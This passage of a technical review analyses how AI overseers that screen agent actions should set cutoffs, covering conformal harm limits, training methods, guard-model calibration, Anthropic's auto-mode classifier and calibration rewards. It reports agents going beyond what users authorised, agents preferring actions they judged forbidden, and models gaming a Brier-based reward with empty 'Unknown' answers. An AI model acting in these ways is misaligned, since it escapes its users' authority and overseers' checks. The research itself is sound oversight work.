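The guarantee holds even for an overseer that assigns scores at random. In the running example, such an overseer meets the 0.5% limit by allowing about 67 of the 1,000 actions, of which five are harmful on average. The expected loss is about 863 + 5 × 49 = 1,108, which is worse than blocking everything. This happens because the method picks the most permissive cutoff that meets the limit, so it allows some actions even when the scores contain no information about which are safe.

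Rahman and colleagues found much the same with a score that ranked corrupted fields worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.39). Under a 2% limit, only 0.04% of the fields that determined where an action was directed were both corrupted and allowed, but the gate interfered with 84% of harmless fields. A score with an AUROC of 0.76 reduced this to 38%, but it relied on information that a real gate wouldn't have. A report that a gate has met its harm limit therefore means little unless it also gives the gate's false-alarm rate.

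If the limit applies to the share of allowed actions that are harmful, random scores can't meet it by blocking some of the actions, because those that remain are just as risky on average. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that the only valid rule in this case is to withhold everything. Even a perfect ranking has to withhold at least

(base rate − limit) / (1 − limit).

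With a base rate of 7.5% and a limit of 1% harmful actions among those allowed, a gate must block at least 6.6% of all actions. The overseer with the true probabilities has to block 40%, because it can't tell which actions within a group are harmful. For a given limit, operators can work out the minimum from the base rate alone, before they build a gate.

### Why an operator might still start from a limit

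Defenders of harm limits can reply that the comparison with costs assumes someone knows the costs. Huang points out that in disease screening, some consequences of an error, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify. Doctors instead require a test to catch a set share of cases, say 95%, and look for the one with the fewest false positives. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) likewise argues that practitioners find costs harder to interpret and choose than upper bounds on error rates. A bank or a regulator can write a limit of one harmful action in 200 into a policy and audit it, but would have more trouble defending a figure for how many interruptions to programmers are as bad as one deleted database.

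This is a good reason to start from a limit, but every limit still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with stopping a harmless action. If the scores are calibrated, operators can find that judgment by solving the cutoff formula for how bad a miss is, and change the limit if they disagree. Without calibrated scores, they can count the harmful and harmless actions that a small change in the cutoff lets through. In Feng and colleagues' test, raising the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.952 let through ten more actions, six of them harmful. The 5% limit thus led to a cutoff that makes sense only if stopping a harmless action is worse than running a harmful one.

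## Which training makes better decisions from the same data

If an overseer's developers know how much harm each kind of error does, and the overseer will screen the same kinds of actions as those in its training data, then a gate needs only one cutoff. Its scores don't need to suit anyone else. Given the same labelled actions, the better training method is the one that produces the gate whose errors do less total harm.

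Early experiments favored decision-focused learning. Later theory showed that which method makes better decisions depends mainly on whether the model can represent the true probabilities, and that two-stage training does better when the model can.

### Early experiments

*Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe, 2018) compared the two methods on three problems. An advertiser chooses channels to reach as many customers as possible, without knowing which customers each channel reaches. A matching program pairs scientific papers, and a pair counts if one paper cites the other. A recommender picks films that together feature as many actors as possible, but must predict each film's cast from viewers' ratings alone.

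They trained the same small neural networks both ways. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, only in two stages, because their decision-focused method needs gradients. The table gives averages over 30 random splits of the data, and higher numbers are better.

| Model and training | Customers reached with 10 channels | Correct matches | Actors covered with 10 films |
|---|---|---|---|
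| One-layer network, decision-focused | 72.6 | 2.5 | 29.8 |
| Two-layer network, decision-focused | 67.6 | 6.2 | 26.3 |
| One-layer network, two-stage | 45.6 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Two-layer network, two-stage | 18.9 | 3.5 | 22.8 |
| Random forest, two-stage | 72.4 | 3.7 | 15.7 |
| Random choice | 18.9 | 2.5 | 16.2 |

The decision-focused networks usually made less accurate predictions. In the advertising problem, the one-layer decision-focused network had 17 times the squared error of the same network trained in two stages. It predicted that every channel had a total reach of at least 13, when most had less than 1. But its predictions closely tracked the differences between channels (r² = 0.94), and an advertiser choosing the best ten channels mainly needs those differences.

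Wilder and colleagues highlight a result from the film problem, where a one-layer network choosing 20 films covered about 2.7 times as many actors with decision-focused training as with two-stage training. But the two-stage version covered only 19 actors, fewer than the 32 covered by random choice. The best two-stage model covered 42 and the best decision-focused model covered 52, about 24% more. The matching problem gives stronger evidence for decision-focused training, since the best decision-focused network made 68% more correct matches than any two-stage model.

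In the synthetic advertising problem, the inputs are enough to reconstruct the unknown quantities almost perfectly. The random forest was flexible enough to do so, and its decisions were then as good as those of a network trained on the decisions themselves.

### When the model can represent the truth

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, compared the methods by regret, which is the expected cost of a model's decisions minus that of the best decisions possible from the same inputs. Unlike decision loss, regret doesn't compare decisions with the best ones in hindsight, so the best policy in the running example has a regret of zero. Model A, which allows the 3% group, has a regret of 150.

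If the model can represent the truth, regret shrinks towards zero as the number of training examples, n, grows. Hu and colleagues first prove a worst-case bound on regret proportional to 1/√n for both methods. The worst case involves many near-ties, where the best option is barely better than the next best. For a gate with a 2% cutoff, the near-ties are actions with a chance of harm very close to 2%.

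Real problems usually have fewer near-ties. Hu and colleagues assume that the share of cases in which the best option wins by less than δ is at most proportional to δ^α, where a higher α means fewer near-ties. In many problems with smoothly varying inputs, α is 1, so halving the margin halves the share of cases within it. The regret then shrinks at these rates (ignoring logarithms):

- n^(−(1+α)/2) for two-stage training, or 1/n when α is 1
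- n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) for decision-focused learning, or 1/n^(2/3) when α is 1.

With 100 times as much data, regret would be 100 times smaller at the two-stage rate and about 22 times smaller at the decision-focused rate.

A toy problem shows where the difference comes from. Someone chooses between two options, and the difference in their costs is x plus random noise, where x lies between −1 and 1. The best choice switches at x = 0. The model already has the right slope and only has to learn where the line crosses zero. Two-stage training estimates this point by averaging the gap between x and the observed cost difference, so every observation helps. With n observations and noise of variance 1, the expected regret is 1/(2n).

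Decision-focused learning looks for the switching point with the lowest loss on the training data. This loss changes only when the switching point moves past an observation, so all points between two neighbouring observations have the same loss. Observations far from zero add the same loss to every plausible switching point, so they don't help choose between them. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 observations, the two-stage regret fell roughly as n^−1.02 and the decision-focused regret as n^−0.67, close to the theoretical rates.

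Liu describes the same effect more generally. Turning predictions into decisions filters out much of the information in the data, which makes learning less efficient when the model has the right form.

Two-stage training has an advantage only if the model's form links clear cases to borderline ones. An overseer that learns a separate score for each group in the running example has no such link. By the cutoff formula, both methods then block a group exactly when its observed rate of harm is above 2%, so they produce the same gate.

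For other kinds of decisions, the advantage may be a constant factor instead of a faster rate. In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) studied smooth problems, such as how much stock to order, where regret shrinks as 1/n under both methods. They prove that two-stage training is still better on average. With enough data, it is also no more likely than decision-focused learning to exceed any given level of regret.

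The proof relies on the objective being nearly flat around the best decision, so regret grows with the square of the error in the model's parameters. Two-stage training estimates these parameters by maximum likelihood, which for yes-or-no outcomes means minimizing log loss. In large samples, this gives the lowest variance the Cramér-Rao bound allows.

For example, suppose a shop loses 1 on each unsold item and 5 on each item it runs out of. It should order enough to meet demand five times out of six. If demand follows a bell curve with a known spread, two-stage training averages all past demand and adds the right safety margin. Decision-focused learning picks the amount that would have met demand five times out of six in the past. Both methods find the right amount given enough data, but the standard variance formulas imply that decision-focused learning needs about 2.2 times as much data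 to reach the same regret.

### When the model has the wrong form

The link between clear and borderline cases can also make decisions worse. Suppose an overseer is given only the number of files a command would change, and must estimate the log-odds of harm as a linear function of that number. The table shows the scores it would learn from log loss with unlimited data in two versions of the running example.

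| Files changed in the 1%, 3% and 60% groups | Scores | Cost at the 2% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.3%, 5.8%, 55.8% | 625 |
| 1, 2 and 21 | 1.5%, 1.9%, 60.2% | 775 |

In both versions, no straight line fits all three groups. In the first, the scores are wrong but still lead to the best decisions. In the second, the distant 60% group flattens the line so much that the 3% group's score falls below the cutoff. Collecting more data would not reduce the resulting regret of 150. Decision-focused learning would place the switch between one and two files in both versions, for a regret of zero.

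Elmachtoub and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When the model is misspecified, neither method's regret has to approach zero as data grows, but the limit for decision-focused learning is never higher than the limit for two-stage training. This is almost true by definition, because with enough data decision-focused learning finds the available parameters with the lowest regret, while two-stage training finds the ones that fit best, which may have higher regret.

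In an experiment testing this, a shop ordered five products using 10 to 50 past observations. Two-stage training had the lowest regret when the model assumed the correct spread of demand. When the model assumed too wide a spread for four of the products, two-stage training had the highest regret, because a wider spread calls for a larger safety margin. The ranking of the training methods reversed gradually as the assumed spread moved from the correct one to the wrong one.

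Hu and colleagues tested both kinds of model and a flexible one on finding the lowest-cost route across a 5 × 5 grid. The costs of the 40 road segments depended on five features through a fifth-degree polynomial. They trained the models on 50 to 1,000 examples and used SPO+ for the decision-focused version because minimizing the exact cost was infeasible.

- With the correct polynomial terms, two-stage training had the lower regret.
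- With a straight-line model, SPO+ had the lower regret, although its decisions could still be poor.
- With a flexible kernel model, which can approximate almost any smooth relationship, two-stage training again did better. Its regret approached zero and was only slightly higher than with the correct terms.

The flexible model's results suggest that improving the model may be a better remedy for misspecification than changing the loss. However, SPO+ took so much computation with this model that Hu and colleagues switched to an approximate training method above 500 examples. Some of the gap may therefore come from incomplete training, though developers would face the same difficulty.

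They also point out that the proof behind SPO+ assumes the model can represent the truth, and they expect two-stage training to do better in that case. The straight-line result shows that SPO+ can still help a misspecified model, but the proof doesn't explain why.

### How much misspecification it takes

Every real model is at least slightly wrong, so a theorem whose conclusion changes with the slightest model error is of limited use. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, addressed this for smooth problems by splitting the regret into three parts.

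| Part of the regret | Method with the advantage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, whatever the amount of data | Decision-focused | It aims for the lowest cost the model can reach |
| Shrinks as 1/√n | Decision-focused | Cost is flat around the parameters it aims for, so small errors hardly matter |
| Shrinks as 1/n | Two-stage, if the model is nearly right | It estimates the parameters more precisely |

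Decision-focused learning is at least as good on the first two parts for any model, which the paper calls a "universal double benefit". But if the model is nearly right, both advantages are small, and the third part can determine which training method makes better decisions when data are limited.

The shop with one product shows roughly how much data decision-focused learning needs to do better than two-stage training when the model is slightly wrong. With a standard deviation of 1, the lowest possible cost is about 1.50 per order. If the model has the right form, the average regret is about 0.75/n for two-stage training and 1.67/n for decision-focused learning. If a slightly wrong spread adds a constant 0.01 to the two-stage regret, decision-focused learning does better once the shop has more than about 92 past observations. If it adds only 0.001, the shop needs about 920.

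Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied the same balance in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* by letting the model's error shrink as the amount of data grows. Two-stage training has the lowest regret if the error shrinks faster than 1/√n, and decision-focused learning beats it if the error shrinks more slowly. If the error shrinks at exactly that rate, two-stage training has less variance but more bias, and either can win. So with four times as much data, a model error half as large is enough to affect which method wins.

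The kind of error matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues show that some errors have almost no effect on decisions, including any that a small change in the model's parameters could imitate. Developers therefore can't conclude from a poor fit alone that they need decision-focused learning. For example, the overseer with groups at one, two and three files fits badly, but its gate makes the best possible decisions.

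### From routes and stock to a gate

Hu and colleagues' results apply to a gate that allows or blocks, because classification is a special case of the problem they study. Their results also cover a gate that can allow, block or ask a person, if the model predicts the loss from each response. The theorems about smooth problems don't apply directly, because a gate switches abruptly between allowing and blocking.

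So for a gate, decision-focused learning has the slower rate of 1/n^(2/3) when α is 1, and it needs more data to do better. In the shop, halving the constant loss from misspecification doubles the number of observations needed before decision-focused learning does better. At the slower rate, the same halving multiplies that number by about 2.8.

A gate compares one score with one cutoff, so developers can often correct a misspecified overseer by moving the cutoff. In the version with 21 files, lowering the cutoff from 2% to 1.7% reduces the cost from 775 to 625. The other problems lack this remedy. Someone choosing a route from 40 predicted costs, for example, has no single number to adjust. A fair test of decision-focused learning for gates would therefore compare it with two-stage training followed by a search for the best cutoff. The experiments on routes, stock and films don't make that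 comparison, so they probably overstate how much a gate would gain from decision-focused learning.

Moving the cutoff can't help an overseer that gives the same score to actions that belong on opposite sides of it, as model A does. The next table shows how much data decision-focused learning needs to avoid this mistake. One overseer can give only two scores, and training determines whether it groups the actions as in model A or model B. The other can score all three groups separately. Each labelled sample contains the three groups in their true proportions, and the table gives the average regret per 1,000 new actions.

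| Labelled actions | Two scores, log loss | Two scores, decision-focused | Three scores, either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 203 | 94 | 105 |
| 800 | 184 | 29 | 30 |
| 3,200 | 163 | 5 | 5 |
| Unlimited | 150 | 0 | 0 |

Log loss almost always leads to model A's grouping. With few labels, the merged group's observed rate of harm also sometimes exceeds 2% by chance, in which case the gate blocks everything and regret rises to 300. Decision-focused learning does better at every sample size, but with 200 labels it finds model B's grouping only about 48% of the time.

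With enough data, giving the overseer a third score works as well as changing the loss. With 200 labels it works slightly worse, because an overseer with three separate scores can mistakenly block the 1% group while allowing the 3% group. Elmachtoub and colleagues (2023) similarly warn that a correct model may need so many parameters that a simpler, misspecified one makes better decisions from a small sample.

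These figures come from a case that favors decision-focused learning, because finding the better of two groupings is easy. A neural network has to use a surrogate loss, which may not lead to either grouping.

### Is a language-model overseer misspecified?

None of these experiments involved a language model, so whether their results apply to one is a matter of judgment. That depends on whether the overseer can learn the correct probability of harm from the input it gets, not on whether that input is complete. Suppose an overseer sees a command to delete branches but not the user's request. It can't know whether the user wanted those branches deleted, but it can still learn how often such commands are harmful. If it learns that rate correctly, it isn't misspecified, and changing the loss wouldn't supply the missing request.

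A large language model fine-tuned on plenty of labelled actions is probably closer to the random forest or kernel model than to a linear model, because it can represent very complicated relationships between a command and its risk. In that case, the theory favors two-stage training, or at least gives little reason to expect the alternative to produce better decisions.

A probe is more likely to be misspecified, because it often computes only a weighted sum of a language model's activations. If no weighted sum ranks actions correctly by risk, training with log loss may fit the clear cases well and the borderline ones poorly. The same could happen to a very small overseer that has to run before every command.

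Fine-tuning on few labels is harder to classify. The full model may be able to represent the true probabilities, but developers often update only a small part of it or stop training early to avoid memorizing the examples. This leaves a much narrower range of models, which may not include the true probabilities. That favors decision-focused learning, but few labels also make it less reliable. In a sample of 800 actions from the running example, about 60 are harmful, and 48 of those belong to the 60% group. Only the other 12 or so help determine whether the gate should treat the 1% and 3% groups differently. Training with log loss could also use the 48 to learn about borderline actions, but only if the model links the groups correctly.

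Developers can train an overseer both ways and compare the losses from each version's decisions on held-out labelled actions. But they would need about 3,900 such actions to show, at two standard errors, that model B's gate leads to smaller losses than model A's. The two gates differ only on the 3% group, and most of the difference in losses comes from the few harmful actions in that group. Developers with that many labels might do better to use most of them for training.

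## What has been measured in language models that check agents

A developer who asks a language model whether an action should run usually gets a verdict without a probability. The verdict depends on a cutoff that nobody chose or wrote down, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behavior.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this for eight models from four families. Each model first made a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, or whether readers would find a comment toxic. It then had to act on its prediction or escalate to a human. The prompt included how often a simple decision tree was right about similar cases. By varying this figure, they estimated how accurate a prediction had to be before a model acted on it at least half the time.

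Under their cost rule, this cutoff is 1 − 1/R, where R is the cost of an error divided by the cost of escalating. The last column of the table gives the value of R implied by this formula.

| Model | Accuracy at which it acts half the time | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
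| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite value |

These prompts didn't mention costs, so the differences come from the models themselves. Neither size nor family predicted them. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a gate that treats errors as about a fifth as serious, and nothing in the prompt would show the change. The figures are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to noisy data. For the two models in the last row, the line doesn't fall to 50% escalation even at perfect accuracy. The table leaves out a fifth data set of ethical dilemmas, on which the models escalated at least 68% of the time with or without the signal.

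The researchers then removed the signal to estimate the accuracy implied by each model's escalation rate. If a model escalates 40% of the time when the prompt reports 80% accuracy, and also 40% of the time on a group of cases without the signal, its implied accuracy for that group is 80%. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and group, the implied accuracy was higher than the model's actual accuracy.

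These errors can cancel out in an average. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but the estimates for individual groups ranged from 38 points too low on some loans to 27 points too high on some comments. The method assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a missing signal also makes a model more cautious, the implied estimates will be too low.

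### Telling a model the costs

The simplest remedy is to state in the prompt how much worse a wrong answer is than escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad, which means a model should escalate when its expected accuracy is below 75%. They then counted how often each model's choice matched this rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
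| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stated penalties made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length. Even in the best result in the table, the model was wrong about one time in eight, although it only had to compare two numbers given in the prompt. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) cites two other experiments on stated penalties. In one, the penalties hardly changed how often language models declined to answer. In the other, they moved the models' behavior in the right direction but left it far from the best policy.

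Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that copy the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with 1. They tested it on four data sets, one of them not used in training, with three wordings of the costs. The model followed the rule every time in 11 of the 12 combinations and 98.3% of the time in the other.

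But this training taught the model only the decision rule. The model still had to be given the probability, and when the researchers removed it, accuracy fell to about 84%. The model made up a probability, typically between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. This does no harm at a cost ratio of 2 or 50, where the cutoffs are 50% and 98%, because every probability in that range leads to the same choice. At a ratio of 4, where the cutoff is 75%, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

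Fine-tuning a model to apply the cutoff formula solves the easier part of the problem, since a gate can apply the formula in one line of code. Estimating the chance of harm is harder, because an overseer checking an unfamiliar shell command has no decision tree to use.

### Accurate rankings with unreliable probabilities

Guard models, which check what users write to a chatbot and what it replies, are much like overseers. Most are language models trained to output a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word can serve as a score. Models that predict words are usually trained with log loss, so developers already train guard models the way supporters of two-stage training recommend.

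*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models on seven data sets. The table shows five of them. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the scores rank harmful messages above harmless ones. F1 depends on the decisions at a cutoff of 50%.

| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 0.138 | 0.483 |
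| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.848 | 0.109 | 0.479 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 0.0875 | 0.326 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.095 | 0.474 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.758 | 0.127 | 1.687 |

Qwen3Guard ranks messages best and has the largest calibration error of the five. Llama Guard 4 ranks them reasonably well, but its log loss is more than twice the 0.693 of a model that scores every message at 50%. A log loss that high comes from errors made with near certainty. Those errors are especially dangerous for a gate with a low cutoff, which lets an action through only when the overseer is confident it is safe.

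Lek and colleagues designed LLaDA-Guard to reduce this overconfidence. It hides parts of a message and measures the log-probability that a language model assigns to the hidden text, first assuming that the message is unsafe and then assuming that it is safe. The difference between the two gives the log-odds of harm. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average calibration error of the 13 models, but that error was almost nine percentage points, which is still large for a gate with a 2% cutoff. Across data sets, the error ranged from 1.9 to 16.0 percentage points.

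Its probabilities also rest on the assumption that half of all messages are harmful. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 under that assumption. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 1/999, which brings the probability down to 0.9%. A gate with a 2% cutoff should therefore allow the action, unless its developers have reason to think the base rate is higher.

*ProbGuard* (2026) describes a guard designed to give calibrated risk estimates. It uses the probabilities that a chatbot assigns to its possible next tokens, and can estimate the risk after the first ten tokens of a reply. The tests compare it with 13 other methods on measures such as the Brier score and calibration error, which don't measure the loss from a particular gate's decisions.

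How useful a model's confidence is also depends on the task. In a small test of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, low stated confidence was a useful sign of error on structured question answering, but of little use on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The test covered only two older models and one software benchmark, so confidence may still be useful with other models or on other programming tasks. But a confidence score that works on structured question answering may not work on a coding agent's actions.

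### Moving the cutoff on a fixed model

*Says Block, Still Acts* trained probes on three language models while each model judged whether a policy allowed an action, then applied the probes while the model chose what to do. In all three models, this change of task left the ranking of test cases intact but made the old cutoff useless. The Qwen probe, for example, ranked the cases perfectly but needed a new cutoff.

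| Model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, old cutoff | New cutoff | New scale and offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.521 | 0.924 | 0.938 |

With the old cutoff, the Qwen and Gemma probes classified essentially every case the same way. Rescaling the scores as well as moving the cutoff was not consistently better than moving the cutoff alone. On kinds of scenario absent from training, the best AUROC was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. These values reflect errors in how the probes ranked cases, which moving the cutoff can't correct.

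The same experiments give a reason to have a gate enforce the verdict instead of leaving it to the agent. In each of 60 scenarios where policy forbade an action the agent could carry out, Gemma correctly judged the action forbidden but still preferred it. Mistral did so in 35 of them and Qwen in 16.

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, built an overseer with an adjustable cutoff. They fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on 7,767 agent actions, about half of them from real business software that they ran themselves. Two language models labelled each action "execute", "ask" or "refuse", and the researchers settled disagreements. The overseer gives a probability for each label. If "refuse" is the most likely, the gate refuses. Otherwise it executes the action when

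P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask)) ≥ cutoff,

and asks a person when the ratio is lower. Operators can therefore choose how often the gate asks, but the cutoff has no effect on refusals.

With a cutoff of 0.68, the overseer chose the right response for 91.0% of test actions. It asked about 5.1% of the actions it should have executed and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. The best general-purpose model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 72.7% of the time, with corresponding error rates of 13.5% and 14.8%. Some of this gap is probably because the overseer learned the annotators' particular rules, while the general-purpose models had no training on these labels. On an email service excluded from training, the overseer asked unnecessarily about 16.5% of actions.

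Chen and colleagues also found the best cutoff for individual services, which was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a help desk. They interpret this as evidence that riskier services need more caution. But they picked each cutoff to minimize the sum of the two error rates, which doesn't depend on how bad either error is. If the scores were calibrated, the sum would be lowest when the cutoff was roughly the proportion of "execute" labels among the actions labelled "execute" or "ask". The differences between services therefore reflect the mix of actions, errors in the scores, or both.

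For the whole test set, that proportion is 0.53, while the best cutoff was 0.68. The scores may lean towards "execute", or too few actions may score between 0.53 and 0.68 for the choice of cutoff to matter much. Either way, an operator who wants the password manager to be safer still has to decide how much worse a leaked password is than an unnecessary question. Chen and colleagues accept that finding a good cutoff for a new setting may take trial and error, but calibrated scores would let the operator calculate it.

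Some of their overseer's training examples also included a short note about the user's preferences, such as a demand for confirmation before anything irreversible. In test cases where adding a note changed the right response, the overseer's accuracy was 88.4% without the note and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. Retraining the overseer without any notes lowered its accuracy on test cases with notes from 87.5% to 74.3%. So a model can learn to adjust its decisions to a user's written preferences, but it may need training examples in which those preferences change the answer.

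### A deployed gate tuned by error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode, which screens the actions of its coding agent Claude Code. Fixed rules first allow low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing files within the project. A classifier built on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks the rest, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs "yes" or "no" as a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage runs the same model on the same input, but with an instruction to reason carefully before answering. The second stage can cancel a block but can't block anything the first stage allowed. Anthropic doesn't mention a probability of harm or a numerical cutoff in its description. The wording of the prompt determines how cautious each stage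 is, and the developers adjusted that wording based on error rates.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The second stage cancels about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. Whether that is a good trade depends on the base rate of overeager actions and on how bad it is to miss one.

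Let b be the share of checked actions that are harmful, and suppose that a miss is M times as bad as a false alarm. Adding the second stage reduces false alarms by 8.1 percentage points and increases misses by 10.4, so it pays when

0.081 × (1 − b) > 0.104 × b × M.

For example, if 10 of 10,000 checked actions are harmful, the second stage prevents about 809 false alarms and lets through about one more harmful action. The second stage is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. The table gives this break-even ratio for several base rates. The last column uses the miss rates for data leaks, where the second stage raises the miss rate by only 3.9 percentage points.

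| Harmful share of checked actions | Break-even ratio, overeager actions | Break-even ratio, data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (the running example) | 10 | 26 |
| 1% | 77 | 206 |
| 0.1% | 780 | 2,100 |
| 0.01% | 7,800 | 21,000 |

With the running example's ratio of 49, the second stage is worthwhile at a base rate of 1% or lower but not at 7.5%. The lower rows are more realistic for a coding agent. If the retry after a false alarm takes ten seconds, 7,800 retries take about 22 hours, so at a base rate of 0.01% the second stage is worthwhile unless the average miss does more damage than a 22-hour delay. Deleting a production database might do that much damage, though deleting a temporary file doesn't. A developer could therefore reasonably run the second stage for most actions and skip it for the most destructive ones.

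The calculation leaves out one drawback of false alarms that strengthens the case for the second stage. Auto mode stops and prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. With the first stage alone, a session of harmless actions would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

The break-even ratios are also uncertain because there are few harmful examples. The 17% miss rate is nine cases out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The difference between the stages comes from only five or six cases, so the true break-even ratio could easily be half or twice the figure in the table.

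In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

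Anthropic also tested different inputs to the classifier. It hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't argue for an action, and it hides the results of the agent's commands because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When the classifier saw only the commands, without the user's messages, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The choice of inputs changes how well the classifier can tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

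A two-stage gate can also use probabilities to decide which cases to send to the second stage. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes an evaluation of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a set of options without writing text. Jev acted as a judge and passed a case to a stronger model when its confidence was below a fixed cutoff. This kept nearly all of the stronger model's accuracy for a little over half the price.

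### Rewards for calibration and penalties for wrong answers

Language models that reason before they answer usually learn to do so through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, guessing is always worthwhile, and the model's stated confidence does not affect its reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence from the reward for correctness. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of c, the expected reward is

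p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence c equals p, the chance that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and adds the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

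The balance between the correctness reward and the Brier penalty matters. With the Brier penalty alone, a model whose confidence c equals its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p). The maximum is zero, which a model can get by giving nonsense answers with 0% confidence. If developers keep the correctness reward but double the Brier penalty, the expected reward is 2p² − p. This is negative when p is between 0 and 50%, so nonsense still gets a higher reward than a real attempt on hard questions.

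In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that models do learn this trick. They trained a small Qwen model with different rewards and tested it on questions with some of the source material removed. On the hardest questions, the model was right 21.0% of the time when trained for correctness alone and 20.3% when the Brier score was subtracted once from that reward. Accuracy fell to 9.6% when the penalty was doubled and was close to zero when the model was trained on the Brier score alone. Some answers were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

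An overseer that only scores other models' actions can't exploit its reward this way, because its score doesn't change whether an action is harmful. But an overseer that gives a verdict and then states its confidence in that verdict could learn to give wrong verdicts on hard cases. Developers who use this format need to check whether the reward encourages this.

A more decision-focused approach is to penalize wrong answers directly. In a scheme that Tan and colleagues take from Kalai and colleagues, a right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. If t is 75%, the penalty is 3. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave their models the same choice with a cost ratio of 4, except that every outcome here is worth one unit more.

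Tan and colleagues prove that averaging these penalties over different values of t produces a reward for calibration. With a weight of 2(1 − t), for instance, a right answer given with confidence c earns

the integral of 2(1 − t) from t = 0 to t = c, which is 1 − (1 − c)²,

and a wrong answer earns −c². That is exactly the reward for correctness minus the Brier score. Like a proper scoring rule, a reward for calibration averages over many cutoffs, while a penalty for wrong answers applies to one.

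In the experiments, models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, and those trained with the Brier score subtracted once were generally well calibrated. Accuracy mostly stayed the same, but one reward that is acceptable under the theory lowered accuracy from 53% to 33% on the easier problems in a mathematics data set. The three models had only about two to four billion parameters and answered questions or solved mathematics problems, so the results may not apply to a large overseer that checks commands.

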